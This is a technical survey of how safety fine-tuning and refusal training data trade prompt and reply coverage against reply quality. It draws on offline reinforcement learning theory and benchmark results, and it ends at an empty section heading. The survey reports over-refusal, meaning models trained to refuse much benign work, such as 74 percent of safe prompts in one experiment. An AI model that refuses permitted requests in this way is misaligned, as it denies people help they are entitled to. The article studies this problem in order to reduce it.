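# Coverage versus quality in safety fine-tuning and refusal training data

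## What safety training data contain, and what coverage and quality mean

Safety fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further so that it declines harmful requests and behaves safely. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, and it will often continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. To change this, developers train it on example requests paired with suitable replies. These examples cost money because people have to write and check them, or another model has to generate them and a classifier has to filter out the bad ones. A developer who can afford ten thousand examples could cover many kinds of harmful request, each with a short stock refusal, or fewer kinds, each with a careful reply that fits the request.

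Safety training sets vary widely in size. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned small open models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 general ones. The safety set for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra contains about 135,000 examples, according to the model's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### Prompts, replies and preference pairs

Kim and Kim illustrate the difficulty with two similarly worded questions. A model should refuse to answer "How do I blow up a house?" but should answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" In a safety set, the first question might be paired with a reply such as "I can't help with that. Blowing up a house is illegal and could kill people." The second would be paired with ordinary instructions to choose a balloon, stretch it, blow into it and tie the neck. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones belong in safety data because a model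 trained only on refusals may start refusing anything that contains the words "blow up".

Two prompts can be similar in subject as well as in wording. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. So they generated boundary pairs, each with two prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer.

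A preference pair instead contains one prompt and two replies, with the better one marked. For the balloon question, the preferred reply would be the instructions, and the rejected one would be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with anything that could cause harm." *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety dataset, builds its pairs for benign prompts this way. The rejected reply is an over-refusal that the model produced naturally, if there is one, and otherwise a forced refusal. For the house question, a refusal is preferred over instructions.

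### How training uses the examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token (a word or fragment of a word) at position $t$ of the target reply, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ combines general instruction data with harmful prompts and their refusals. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the target. Nothing in the formula compares the target with a worse reply, and no term concerns a prompt outside $\mathcal{D}$. What the model does with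 every other request depends on how it generalizes.

Developers can also weight the parts of the data differently. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives harmful and benign examples separate loss terms and balances them with a coefficient between 0 and 1.

Preference tuning does use the comparison. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, set out the standard account, in which each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and people prefer the reply $y^+$ to the reply $y^-$ with probability

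$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}.$$

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88 percent of the time. One way to use the pairs is to fit a reward model, which predicts $r$, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and replaces the reward with $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning and $\beta$ is a constant. Training then widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected reply, relative to the gap under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

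Training against a reward model is a form of reinforcement learning, and most of the theory of data coverage uses reinforcement learning terms. A state is the situation an agent faces, and an action is what it does there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward is a number that scores the result. Song and colleagues apply these terms to language models by treating the prompt as the state (which they call the "context"), the whole response as a single action, and the language model as the policy. The reward function scores the prompt and response together. One could instead treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, but the next state would then always be the old text plus the new token. Because nothing unpredictable happens between actions, Song and colleagues consider treating the whole response as one action a reasonable simplification.

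Under this mapping SFT is a form of behavioral cloning: it copies the actions in a dataset without using rewards. DPO is an offline method, since it works from a fixed set of prompts and replies. Online reinforcement learning has the model write new replies during training and scores them as they come. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model,

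$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's replies have drifted from those the reference model would give.

With the online method, the developer supplies mainly prompts, and much of the care that would have gone into writing replies goes into the grader. During training, NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron 3 Nano writes 16 replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained partly on a synthetic safety set compares them (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge with a nine-attribute rubric, used to train the open-weight model Beam. Under the rubric's safety item, the judge checks whether a reply keeps appropriate boundaries "without over-refusing". A second grader lowers the reward for replies that withhold content, including unwarranted refusals.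 A grader without such criteria would reward refusal whether or not the prompt warranted it.

### Two kinds of coverage, and quality

"Coverage" has more than one meaning in this literature, and arguments about it go wrong when the meanings run together.

Prompt coverage is how much of the range of real-world requests the training prompts represent. A set with no German prompts has a coverage gap, as does a set with no jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the model's training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA deliberately widened its coverage. The company kept its older prompts on content safety and common jailbreaks, then added prompts on demographic bias and copyright reproduction, prompts likely to cause over-refusal, and indirect prompt injections, which place a malicious instruction inside material the model has to read. For Nemotron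 3 Ultra, the company translated the resulting 45,000 English examples into six more languages.

Response coverage is how much probability the data-generating model gives to the responses a good policy would choose. Song and colleagues measure it with the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the good policy and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the replies in the data. Suppose a good policy would decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest in half of its replies, but the data-generating model writes such a reply once in a thousand attempts. The ratio is then 500, and a hundred samples will most likely contain no such reply, so picking the best of them does not help. Offline reinforcement learning uses a closely related quantity, the concentrability coefficient C*. Its standard precaution against poor coverage is pessimism, which scores each option by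 a lower bound on its value.

Response quality is how closely the responses in the data match what the model should say, including its reasons. Replying only "I can't help with that" to a person who mentions suicide, for example, is safe but poor. The pipeline for Nemotron 3 Super therefore assigns every prompt a response policy before generating any text. Depending on the prompt, the policy is to offer resources such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the benign part of the request and ignore the malicious part.

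Quality can matter even when the prompts stay the same. Kim and Kim took one set of harmful prompts and varied only the replies. In one version, each reply gave a stock refusal followed by the reasons, and in another it gave only the reasons. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark after training on the first version and 71 percent after training on the second. With the second version, its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one benchmark but rose from 2 to 6 percent on another, so the large gain may have come with some loss of safety.

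A dataset can have both coverage and quality, with careful replies to hundreds of kinds of request, but it costs more. When the budget is fixed, the two compete. In a thousand hours, experts can write 12,000 replies at five minutes each, or 1,000 more careful ones at an hour each.

The same choice arises when a model writes the refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, to refuse about 40,000 harmful political prompts, and used a classifier to check its responses. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88 percent) had no acceptable refusal. This was a failure of response coverage, since the model seldom produced the right reply to those prompts. Discarding them, as is usual, would have turned it into a failure of prompt coverage, quite possibly where coverage matters most, because the prompts the model failed to refuse may be the hardest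 ones.

López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs for failed prompts. "Graft" attaches a generic refusal from elsewhere in the data to each one. This takes little computation, but the refusal is unrelated to the request. "Escalate" retries the prompt through up to four tiers of resampling and stronger instructions until the model writes its own refusal. This takes more computation and leaves 79 prompts, or 0.20 percent, unresolved. The researchers do not claim that either repair produces the better model.

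Quality control can also reduce coverage. NVIDIA translated its translated examples back into English and discarded those whose meaning had drifted, which removed 10 to 15 percent of the examples in each language. The loss is trivial if those examples were a random sample, but idiomatic or oddly phrased requests are likely to translate badly, and people sometimes phrase harmful requests that way.

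### Attack success and over-refusal

Two error rates indicate whether money was spent on the right examples. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful response. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses.

Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero. Likewise, a model that answers every prompt never over-refuses. Training can bring a model close to refusing everything. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the political refusals completed by Escalate, with no benign data, its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, but its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2 to 74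 percent.

It is tempting to conclude that safety and helpfulness lie at opposite ends of one scale, so that a model's refusal rate reveals its safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content (r = −0.032). Some of their results on OR-Bench, a large set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, show how freely the two can vary:

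| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refuses two in five benign prompts and complies with more than a tenth of harmful ones. Qwen does well on both measures. These figures are compatible with the steep trade-off in the political experiment. López-Ávila and colleagues followed a single model as it was trained on more refusals of one kind, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared models whose developers had used different data and methods. Adding more of the same refusals may well increase refusals of benign prompts while reducing compliance with harmful ones, and a better choice of data can still reduce both.

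Some researchers combine the two rates into one number. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design tasks at three levels of biological risk and computed Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the riskiest level minus the refusal rate on the benign one. A model that separates the two levels perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, about 95 percent of all prompts. Because the three levels are equal in size, it must have refused at least roughly 85 percent of the benign tasks, so its J can be no higher than about 0.15.

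A score of this kind is based on the assumption that models should refuse the riskiest prompts. Weidener and colleagues wrote their riskiest prompts as legitimate research tasks, so a model that answers them may be competently following a more permissive policy. Over-refusal and response quality also cannot be measured until someone has decided what the model should say.

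## What offline reinforcement learning proves about coverage and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed dataset with no chance to collect more. For example, a hospital might want to use its records of past treatments and patient outcomes to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on anyone. The records cover only the treatments its doctors chose, and theorists study how good a policy the hospital can learn from them and how that depends on what the doctors tried. A developer with a fixed set of prompts and replies is in a similar position, although refusal data usually lack rewards, such as the patient outcomes in the hospital's records.

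The theorems below measure a learned policy by its shortfall, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one.

### Covering the best policy or covering every policy

A policy meets some state-action pairs often and others rarely. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of that pair in the data. In tasks with many steps, $d^{\pi}$ gives later steps less weight, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient

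$$C^{*} = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. Because both sets of shares add up to 1, the coefficient cannot fall below 1, and it equals 1 only when the data look exactly like the best policy's own behavior. If the best policy uses a pair that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

If fraud makes up 10 percent of the harmful requests a model receives but only 2 percent of its training prompts, and every training reply is right, the ratio for fraud is 5, so C* is at least 5. If fraud instead makes up 10 percent of the training prompts but only a fifth of the replies to those prompts are right, the ratio is again 5. A shortage of prompts and a shortage of good replies raise C* in the same way, so a developer cannot tell from C* which shortage to fix. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *When Should We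 Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* With robots and self-driving cars, C* can exceed 1 even when the demonstrator acts perfectly, because the learner may start from different situations once it is in use.

Many earlier results in offline reinforcement learning required much broader data. They took the largest ratio over all policies, including bad ones, so the data had to cover actions that no sensible policy would take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this with a tree-shaped task. At each of $H$ steps the learner chooses among $A$ actions, and every choice leads to a new branch. No dataset can give every one of the $A^H$ paths more than a $1/A^H$ share, so the all-policy coefficient is at least $A^H$, which is about a million with two actions and 20 steps. But a dataset that follows the best path half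 of the time has a C* of at most 2.

For a learner that acts on its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty, Jiang and Xie give an error bound that grows with the square root of the all-policy coefficient. For a pessimistic learner, they replace that coefficient with the coefficient of a single policy chosen for comparison. This can be the best policy or, if the data cover the best policy poorly, a good one that the data cover well.

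### The error that pessimism removes

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why trusting the estimates is dangerous. They split the shortfall of any learned policy into spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. If the learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value, the optimization error is zero or negative, so any shortfall must come from spurious correlation or intrinsic uncertainty.

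Both are easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state in which the learner simply picks an option. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean reward of option $a$ and $\hat r(a)$ its average in the data. If the learner picks $\hat a$ because it has the highest average, and the best option is $a^{*}$, then

$$r(a^{*}) - r(\hat a)\ \le\ \underbrace{\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}\ +\ \underbrace{r(a^{*}) - \hat r(a^{*})}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}.$$

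Spurious correlation is the amount by which the learner overrates its own choice. Each average may be unbiased, but the learner picks the option with the highest one, and an option is more likely to be picked if chance has raised its average. Intrinsic uncertainty is the amount by which the learner underrates the best option. This term has no selection effect because which option is best does not depend on the data.

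Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and option A averages 0.80 over 1,000 samples while option B averages 1.00 over 2. A learner that compares averages picks B on very thin evidence. An option that succeeds half the time has a 25 percent chance of succeeding twice in a row. If the data contain ten such options with two samples each, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of them averages 1.00.

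A pessimistic learner compares lower confidence bounds instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95 percent confidence $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69, which gives these bounds:

| Option | Samples | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
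|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The pessimistic learner picks A. It would switch to B if B kept its perfect record through 32 samples. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a slightly wider margin so that the bounds hold for all options at once. With two options, the wider margin lowers A's bound to about 0.75 and B's to just below zero, so the learner still picks A.

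Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even when most of the data are good. For any dataset size from 500 samples up, they construct problems in which the best option supplies at least 91 percent of the samples, yet picking the option with the highest average has an expected shortfall of nearly 0.3. This shortfall comes from poor options that appear only once or twice. Under the same conditions, the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples.

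Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. If the margin is at least as large as the estimation error, the learner's score for its chosen option cannot exceed that option's true value, so it never overrates its choice. Jiang and Xie derive what remains in two steps. Write $r^{-}(a)$ for the lower bound on option $a$. The true value of the chosen option is at least its lower bound, and its lower bound is at least that of the best option, because the learner chose the highest. Therefore

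$$r(a^{*}) - r(\hat a)\ \le\ r(a^{*}) - r^{-}(a^{*}).$$

The bound on the learner's shortfall depends only on its uncertainty about the best option, however little it knows about the others. If A is the best option in the example, the guarantee limits the shortfall to twice A's margin, or about 0.09. If B is the best, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. B may succeed every time, in which case the pessimistic learner loses about 0.2 by choosing A, and it could not have learned this from two samples.

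Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always avoid this kind of shortfall. For any learner, there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant multiple of the intrinsic uncertainty. Only more data on the best option reduces that uncertainty. Jin and colleagues call this an "oracle property" because the pessimistic learner does about as well as if it had been given the relevant actions in advance. The learner can also do better than the people who produced the data. If they often took a bad action and sometimes the best one, it can use the rewards to identify the best one.

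Supervised fine-tuning on refusals cannot use pessimism in this form, because without rewards the learner has no estimated values to lower.

### How fast the error falls

The contextual bandit is the closest of the standard problems to answering a single request. The learner sees one of $S$ states, takes one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Answering one prompt fits this description if the whole reply counts as one action. For a pessimistic learner with $N$ samples and at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a shortfall of at most about

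$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{*}-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from those factors. With 1,000 states the expression takes these values:

| C* | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.096 |

Because the formula omits constants, its values can be compared with each other but do not predict real error rates. With pure expert data, ten times as many samples cut the error by a factor of ten. When C* is 2 or more, the same increase cuts it by a factor of only a little over three. At 100,000 samples, raising C* from 1 to 1.1 increases the error about as much as removing three quarters of a pure expert dataset.

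The term $S/N$ comes from states in which the data never contain the best action. Rare states cause it, even when every example is perfect. Suppose that one kind of request is very common and that each of the others makes up one request in $N$. A random sample of $N$ examples has about a 37 percent chance of missing each rare kind. Together the missed kinds make up roughly $0.37\,S/N$ of all requests, and a learner that treats every state separately has no relevant data when one of them comes up. Pessimism doesn't help there, because it can only choose among actions that have some data.

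Pessimism is not always the best method even where it applies. In a bandit with a single state, C* is 1 divided by the best option's share of the data. If C* is below 2, the best option makes up more than half of the samples, so a learner can find it by ignoring the rewards and picking the most common option. The expected shortfall of that rule falls exponentially with the amount of data. When C* is 1.5, it is at most 0.003 after 100 samples and less than 0.00001 after 200. Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for the pessimistic learner is on the order of $\sqrt{C^{*}/N}$, or about 0.12 after 100 samples. But picking the most common option can fail completely when C* is above 2, and which case applies is usually unknown. With a very large penalty, the pessimistic learner also picks the most common option, and with no penalty it picks the one with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and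 colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty gives the best rate in both cases.

When most of the data are good, cloning is safe with one state but can fail with several. For any $C^{*}$ between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a contextual bandit in which copying the most common action in each state has a shortfall that never drops below $C^{*}-1$, no matter how much data is collected. The wrong actions are concentrated in a few states, where they are the majority. Safety data could easily have this flaw. If the guidelines for annotators are too strict about medication, a dataset may be 90 percent right overall even though most of its responses about medication are wrong refusals. Collecting more examples under the same guidelines would not correct the error.

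For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the minimum amount of data they proved necessary, or 100 times when the discount factor is 0.9. Later work removed that excess. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a pessimistic method that estimates how the environment behaves and then plans using that estimate. The method needs only the minimum amount of data, up to logarithmic factors, under a version of C* that limits how much any one very common state-action pair can count. This result has no minimum dataset size, while the best previous result of this kind held only for datasets at least on the order of $SC^{*}/(1-\gamma)^5$ samples. With 1,000 states, a C* of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 200 million samples.

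These rates all apply to "tabular" problems, in which the states form a finite list and learning about one state gives no information about another. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results still exist only for relatively basic settings. The tabular rates don't account for language models' ability to generalize between prompts.

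### Cloning expert data or learning from rewards

Kumar and colleagues compare behavioral cloning with conservative offline reinforcement learning, their name for a pessimistic method, on tasks with many steps. They assume that the total reward in any episode is at most 1, as in a task that a robot either completes or fails. Let $H$ be the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfalls are at most

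$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^{*}-1)\,H}{2} + \frac{S H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{conservative RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^{*} S H}{N}} + \frac{C^{*} S H}{N}.$$

In cloning's bound, the term $(C^{*}-1)H/2$ does not contain $N$. A cloned policy imitates whatever the data contain, including the mistakes, so more of the same data do not remove this part of the error. Everything in the bound for conservative RL shrinks as data accumulate. With 1,000 states, an effective length of 10 and a million samples, the bounds come to:

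| C* | Cloning | Conservative RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

With 100 million samples and a C* of 1.1, cloning's bound is still 0.50, while the other bound has dropped to about 0.01. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that cloning does worse on any particular task, but it does show that a little impurity in the data is enough to lose cloning's guarantee when tasks are long.

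At C* = 1, cloning looks ten times better in the table, partly because the general bound for conservative RL is loose there. Kumar and colleagues prove that with pure expert data every offline learner has a worst-case shortfall of at least about $SH/N$, and cloning reaches that limit up to logarithmic factors. The whole error comes from states missing from the data, where a tabular learner can only guess, with or without rewards. So if the demonstrations are perfect and nothing is known about how states resemble one another, no algorithm can make up for missing coverage.

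Rewards can still help when the data are nearly perfect, if only a few states are critical. Kumar and colleagues define a non-critical state as one where many actions are almost as good as the best and the rest are clearly worse. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. Cloning uses data to reproduce the demonstrator's exact route across the room, even though many others would work. A learner with rewards can quickly discover that many actions there are good enough. Kumar and colleagues prove that a form of offline RL that stays close to the data does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, when no more than about $1/H$ of the time is spent in critical states. The proof covers a simplified case in which states appear in the data as often as the best policy visits them, and every state-action pair appears a minimum number of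 times. In a task such as walking along a cliff edge, every state is critical and the advantage disappears.

Similarly, in a reply to a harmful request, the choice of whether to provide the dangerous part may be critical, while most choices of wording are not. Training on a set of expert refusals gives each token the same weight in the loss, whether or not it matters for safety.

Kumar and colleagues' most surprising result is that noisy data with rewards can train a better policy than the same amount of expert data. An expert driver stays on the road, so a record of expert driving contains little about how to recover from drifting onto the verge. A policy cloned from that record has little to copy when it drifts, and a long trip gives it many chances to drift. A driver who sometimes wanders off and returns supplies examples of recovery, and the rewards show which maneuvers worked.

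The formal result requires the data to cover the best policy's main states well. Wherever the best policy spends at least a share $b/H$ of its time, the data must have a share of at least $b$. The shortfall of conservative RL is then at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^{*}S}{N}.$$

The number of states now appears without being multiplied by the length of the task. With a million states, an effective length of 100, 100 million samples, a $b$ of 0.001 and a C* of 2, the noisy-data bound is about 0.08. The limit for pure expert data, $SH/N$, is 1, which is as bad as possible when rewards cannot exceed 1. With a thousand states, the expert-data limit is lower, at 0.001, while the noisy-data bound is about 0.06. So noisy data helps when the task is long and there are too many states for expert demonstrations to visit.

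Kumar and colleagues state the advantage more simply, as an error that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$, which they get by choosing a very small $b$. But the error in their setting can never exceed 1, so a bound of $\sqrt{H}$ guarantees nothing by itself, and the numerical comparison is more informative. They also tested the prediction on simulated robots and Atari games.

When a single reply to a single prompt is treated as one action, $H$ is 1. A mistake cannot compound over later steps, so the long-horizon argument for noisy data does not apply. The argument applies better to long conversations and to agents that take many actions, where an early mistake can lead to a situation that no expert demonstration contains.

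In those settings, however, a grader often judges only the finished conversation or task. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that if the goal is the sum of the rewards at each step, but the data give only one score for the whole sequence, the error bound grows by a factor of $H$, the number of steps. Since error falls with the square root of the amount of data, a ten-step task needs about 100 times as many sequences to reach the same bound. They prove that this extra factor is unavoidable, even when each state offers only two actions and nothing in the environment is random. Comparisons between two whole sequences give the same dependence on length and coverage, up to constants that depend on how people make the comparisons.

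A learner can need far more data if a sequence counts as a success only when every step succeeds. In the worst case, it needs on the order of $2^H$ sequences, or about a million for 20 steps, even with good coverage. "Never do anything unsafe during the task" is a goal of this type. Ren and Xie also show that such goals can be learned from a reasonable amount of data when the overall score preserves enough information about the individual steps. A safety label that records which action was unsafe avoids the problem.

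### A fixed budget of 1,000 examples

The following calculation, which is the author's illustration and not a published result, puts coverage and quality on the same scale. Suppose a model receives 1,000 equally common kinds of request, and the developer can collect only 1,000 training examples. The model only memorizes, so it gives the reply in the data for each kind it has seen and falls back on its earlier behavior for the rest. Let the fallback failure rate $f$ be the share of uncovered kinds on which it misbehaves.

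One developer buys five perfect examples for each of 200 kinds of request. The other 800 kinds have no examples, and the model fails on a share $f$ of them, so its overall error rate is $0.8f$. A second developer buys one example of every kind, but a tenth of the replies are wrong. The learner memorizes the wrong replies along with the right ones, so its error rate is 0.1. The two error rates are equal when $0.8f = 0.1$, or $f = 0.125$, and the broad dataset is better when $f$ is higher than that.

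The second developer could also check the data. Deleting the 100 wrong examples leaves 100 kinds uncovered and an error rate of $0.1f$, while correcting them brings the error rate to zero.

| Fallback failure rate $f$ | 200 kinds, all perfect | 1,000 kinds, a tenth wrong | Wrong examples deleted | Wrong examples corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.125 | 10% | 10% | 1.25% | 0% |
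| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Deletion helps whenever $f$ is below 1, because a wrong example guarantees failure and removing it leaves some chance of success. The cleaned-up broad dataset beats the narrow one at every value of $f$ above zero. But the table leaves out the cost of finding the mistakes. If a reviewer has to read all 1,000 replies, the money spent on that review might instead have paid for better replies.

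The value of $f$ at which the two datasets tie depends on the quality of the broad data. If a share $e$ of the broad dataset's examples is wrong, and the narrow dataset covers a share $c$ of the kinds, they tie at $f = e/(1-c)$. With one wrong example in a hundred, the narrow dataset does better only if $f$ is below 0.0125. The setup also puts the narrow dataset at some disadvantage, because a memorizing learner gains nothing from the second to fifth examples of a kind, while a real model may learn from the variety among them.

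Real models also do not memorize in this way. Training on some kinds of request changes how they respond to others, so $f$ is not fixed before training. The model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained only on political refusals gives a rough idea of how much $f$ can change. It gave unsafe responses 0.14 percent of the time and refused 74 percent of safe prompts. If these rates stand in for $f$, the narrow dataset's error would be about 0.1 percent if all the uncovered requests were harmful and 59 percent if they were all benign but sounded dangerous. Narrow data could therefore appear to work very well or very badly, depending on which requests the developer tests.

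Jiang and Xie describe measures of coverage that allow for generalization because they depend on the features a learner uses to represent states and actions. If values are a weighted sum of features, the data need only vary along the same feature directions as the best policy's state-action pairs, even if they don't contain those pairs. For a pair with feature vector $\phi$, the measure is $\phi^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi$, where $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the data.

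For example, suppose that half of a dataset consists of refusals to English requests about weapons and the other half of refusals to German requests about fraud. In terms of exact pairs, the data do not cover a German request about weapons, so C* is infinite. If each refusal is instead described by two features, one for "about weapons" and one for "in German", the two halves of the data have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the new case has (1, 1), and the feature-based measure is 4. The data cover both features, so the learner can add their contributions to estimate the value of refusing the new request. This works only if that value is a sum of separate contributions from subject and language, and if the model represents requests that way. If the model represents German requests about weapons by features unrelated to those for English ones, the new request is uncovered by the feature-based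 measure too.

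## Experiments that vary coverage and quality in control tasks

The bounds describe worst cases, mostly for learners that treat every state separately. Experiments in simulated control tasks test neural networks, which generalize between states. In a simulator, a researcher can generate any mix of data, train a policy on it, and measure the reward the policy earns.

### Algorithms that need coverage and algorithms that need quality

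Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine algorithms on data from six small environments (two classic control tasks, two gridworlds and two miniature Atari games). For each environment, they collected datasets of equal size from five sources: a random policy, a trained expert, an expert that chose actions at random 20% of the time, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, and the expert's whole training history (replay data). With repetitions, this made 150 datasets and 6,750 training runs.

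They measured coverage and quality separately:

$$\mathrm{SACo} = \frac{u}{u_{\text{replay}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TQ} = \frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

State-action coverage (SACo) compares the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset with the number in the replay data. Trajectory quality (TQ) rescales the dataset's average total reward per episode so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. If random play averages 20 points and the expert averages 200, a dataset that averages 65 has a TQ of 0.25.

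Unlike the concentrability coefficient C*, SACo counts every distinct state-action pair equally, including pairs that no good policy would use. Random data can therefore score well on SACo and still omit pairs that the best policy uses.

| Algorithms | How they learn | Data on which they did well |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Copy the actions in the data | High TQ |
| DQN and two variants | Estimate the value of every action and take the highest | High SACo |
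| BCQ, CQL and CRR | Estimate values, but stay close to the data | High TQ, high SACo, or moderate levels of both |

With high-quality data, cloning was competitive with the best offline reinforcement learning methods. The remaining two algorithms performed erratically and tended to do better with high-coverage data. Replay data, which balance coverage and quality, worked well for most algorithms.

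Two features of the design limit these results. The expert data had high quality and low coverage, while the random and mixed data had lower quality and higher coverage, so the two properties often changed together. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested policies in the environment throughout each run and scored the run by its best one. A purely offline learner can't do that, and this scoring method probably inflates the results of unstable algorithms most.

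Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, isolated the effect of coverage more cleanly. They trained DQN and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on data from near-optimal policies, then repeated the experiment after ensuring that the data included every possible state-action pair at least once. DQN improved substantially in all six environments. CQL hardly changed, because it had already learned well from the narrow data.

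The difference comes from how the two methods handle gaps in the data. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimates for the states that follow. If it overestimates an action that never appears in the data, the error spreads back to states that the data cover well. CQL lowers its estimates for poorly represented actions, and this pessimism keeps such errors from spreading.

Even when the data covered every state-action pair, both algorithms did worse as the data moved further from the behavior of an optimal policy. Santos and colleagues suggest that lopsided data slow the spread of value estimates from one state to another. They also built a four-state problem in which the learner's features overlap, so that learning about one state-action pair changes its estimate for another. They varied only the proportions of the data. When the first pair made up about half of the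 data, the learner chose correctly in both states where it had a choice, but above about 65 percent, it chose wrongly in both.

### Noisy data against expert data

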